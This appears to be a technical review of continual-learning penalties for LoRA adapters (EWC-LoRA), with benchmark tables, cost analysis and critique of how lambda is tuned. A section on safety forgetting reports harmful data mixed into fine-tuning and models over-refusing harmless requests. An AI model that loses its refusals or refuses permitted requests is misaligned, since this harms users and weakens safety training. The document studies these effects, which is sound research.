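Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combine LoRA with EWC. Their method, EWC-LoRA, uses one adapter for every task. After each task, it adds AB to the model's weights and starts the adapter again from zero. During the next task it adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(AB)ᵢ²

where the sum runs over the entries of the full matrix AB, and F is the running total of the old tasks' Fisher values, multiplied by 0.9 at each new task. The anchor is therefore the latest weights, as in online EWC. F is zero during the first task, so the penalty protects what the model learns after pre-training but not the pre-training itself.

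Computing separate importances for A and B would save memory, because they are much smaller than the full matrix. But the model depends on the product of A and B. For example, if a single weight ab has importance 1 and the old task ended with a = b = 1, then by the chain rule a and b also have importance 1 each. Moving to a = 2 and b = 0.5 leaves the product unchanged, so it does no harm, but the separate penalties add up to 0.625. Moving both factors to 1.5 changes the product by 1.25, so the penalty should be 0.78, but the separate penalties add up to only 0.25.

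Zheng and colleagues compared several penalties on CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks, using an image transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Stability is 100% minus the average relative drop from each task's best accuracy. Plasticity is the accuracy on a task just after learning it, relative to a model fine-tuned on that task alone.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
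|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% |
| Uniform | 83.02% | 92.26% | 94.63% |
| Full-matrix Fisher, computed once in advance | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% |
| Separate Fishers for A and B | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% |
| Full-matrix Fisher, updated after each task | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% |

The uniform penalty reduces forgetting but hinders new learning so much that the final accuracy is no better than without a penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on permuted MNIST. Zheng and colleagues report only one result for the uniform penalty, so a different penalty strength might have done better.

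They blame the precomputed Fisher's poor result partly on directions that belong to the frozen weights. I find this unconvincing, because their own proof shows that the gradient with respect to the full weights is the same as the gradient with respect to the change AB. A more likely reason is that a Fisher computed in advance can't reflect the solutions the model reaches later.

Adding up the Fishers from all tasks may matter less than the theory implies. In a test with one random seed, adding them up without decay gave 87.64%, while keeping only the latest task's Fisher gave 86.63%.

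#### What it costs

With batches of 128 images, training with the penalty needed about 24 GB of memory, compared with 18 GB for LoRA without it, and took almost the same time. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA, which use task-specific adapters, needed 20 GB and 37 GB.

Zheng and colleagues stress that EWC-LoRA's storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but the fixed amount is large. A 768 × 768 matrix, typical of this transformer, has about 590,000 Fisher values, while a rank-10 adapter for it has 15,360 numbers. Storing a separate adapter for each task would take less space than the Fisher values until about the 39th task.

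#### How it compares with other adapters

The next table gives final accuracy on four class-incremental benchmarks. DomainNet has five tasks and the others have ten each. CL-LoRA is another method with task-specific adapters.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 82.99% | 69.79% | 64.87% | 40.01% |
| InfLoRA | 86.34% | 71.01% | 74.41% | 50.75% |
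| SD-LoRA | 86.77% | 71.27% | 72.93% | 55.23% |
| CL-LoRA | 87.65% | 71.06% | 78.72% | 57.62% |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91% | 73.46% | 72.86% | 59.89% |
| All data together | 92.82% | 76.84% | 81.69% | 65.01% |

EWC-LoRA improves on unprotected LoRA by about nine points on average. It has the best score on three of the four datasets, although its lead on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. It trails CL-LoRA by almost six points on ImageNet-R, so CL-LoRA has a slightly higher average across the four datasets. The comparison includes no replay method.

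These scores are surprisingly high for a penalty in the class-incremental setting, where EWC had reached 8.24% on CIFAR-100. Pre-training explains most of the difference. Sequential fine-tuning with no protection reached 79.09% here, against 7.71% in Van de Ven and colleagues' experiment, so the pre-trained features must separate most of the classes before the first task begins. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also take their classes from ImageNet, and the transformer had probably learned to tell many of them apart during pre-training. The penalty mainly has to preserve distinctions the model can already make, which is much easier than learning them.

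Longer task sequences are still harder. When Zheng and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of five, EWC-LoRA's accuracy fell from 89.98% to 85.46%, while unprotected LoRA fell from 87.15% to 74.78%. On ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA fell from 76.36% to 70.18%, and SD-LoRA overtook it. As the model learned more tasks, the stored Fisher values also resembled each old task's original values less and less, although the ranking of the weights changed only slightly.

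### Language models and safety training

Zheng and colleagues also trained two language models on four text-classification datasets in sequence, in three orders. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39%, against 75.01% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes perpendicular to the earlier ones. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it averaged 63.08%, against 60.30% for TreeLoRA, the better of two other adapter methods.

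Fine-tuning can also make a language model forget its safety training, even if the new data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety as the old task and the user's data as the new one. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems, film reviews or programming.

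The methods compared with EWC included LwF and dark experience replay (DER). This version of LwF keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to those of the safe model. DER stores a few safety examples (250 for maths and reviews, 500 for programming) along with the safe model's outputs, and trains the new model to reproduce those outputs.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer according to a separate judge model. Task scores are in brackets.

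| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

EWC preserved some safety in all three tests, but it was far less reliable than DER. The penalty looks too weak for maths, where the model learned the task almost as well as it did without the penalty but lost much of its safety. It looks too strong for programming, where the task score fell by more than half. A separate λ for each task might narrow the gap with DER. EWC's lack of stored safety examples doesn't fully explain its poor results, because LwF also stored none and did much better on maths and programming.

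The other methods have weaknesses too. Alssum and colleagues repeated the maths test with harmful examples mixed into the user's data. LwF held up when these made up 10% of the data, but at 20% its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. But DER made the model too cautious. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also warns that adding too many safety examples makes models reject harmless questions. Alssum and colleagues didn't test EWC on the poisoned data.

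### How researchers choose λ

Researchers usually try a range of values for λ and keep the one that works best, rather than using the Bayesian value. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 10 billion and settled on 10 million for a Fisher computed with observed labels. With the exact Fisher, the best value was 100,000, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 87.91% to 88.32%.

The best λ for sampled labels was also 10 million. It should have matched the best λ for the exact version, because sampled labels give the same importances on average. Averaging gradients over batches of 128 before squaring them would produce a gap of about this size, but the published algorithm squares each example's gradient separately. Whatever the cause, a λ this large can't be read as the relative amount of data in the old tasks.

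Tuning can make these penalties look better than they would in real use. Choosing λ by final accuracy requires the whole task sequence and test data from every old task, but in real continual learning, future tasks are unknown. Raghunathan and colleagues designed their method for this setting, yet they used a different λ for each of their three MNIST benchmarks (500, 2,000 and 5,000).

Choosing the best of many noisy results also exaggerates performance. If ten values of λ are equally good and each measured accuracy has a random error of about one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it really is. The comparison is also unfair if only one method gets such a search. Zheng and colleagues took the settings for rival methods from the original papers where they could. But they used the same λ on all four image datasets, which leaves much less room for lucky choices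 than tuning it on each one. Their lead of 0.26 points on CIFAR-100 could still easily be luck, while their leads of more than two points on DomainNet and ImageNet-A are harder to explain as luck.

A fairer test would choose λ on a different sequence of tasks, or on the first few tasks of the same sequence, and then keep it fixed. It would also report stability and plasticity over a range of λ values, as Zheng and colleagues do.

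A developer who keeps some old examples to tune λ may do better to train on them instead. When Alssum and colleagues cut DER's store to 50 safety examples, the attack success rate after maths training was 3.5%, even though 10% of the user's data was harmful. With EWC and entirely harmless data, it was 44.8%.
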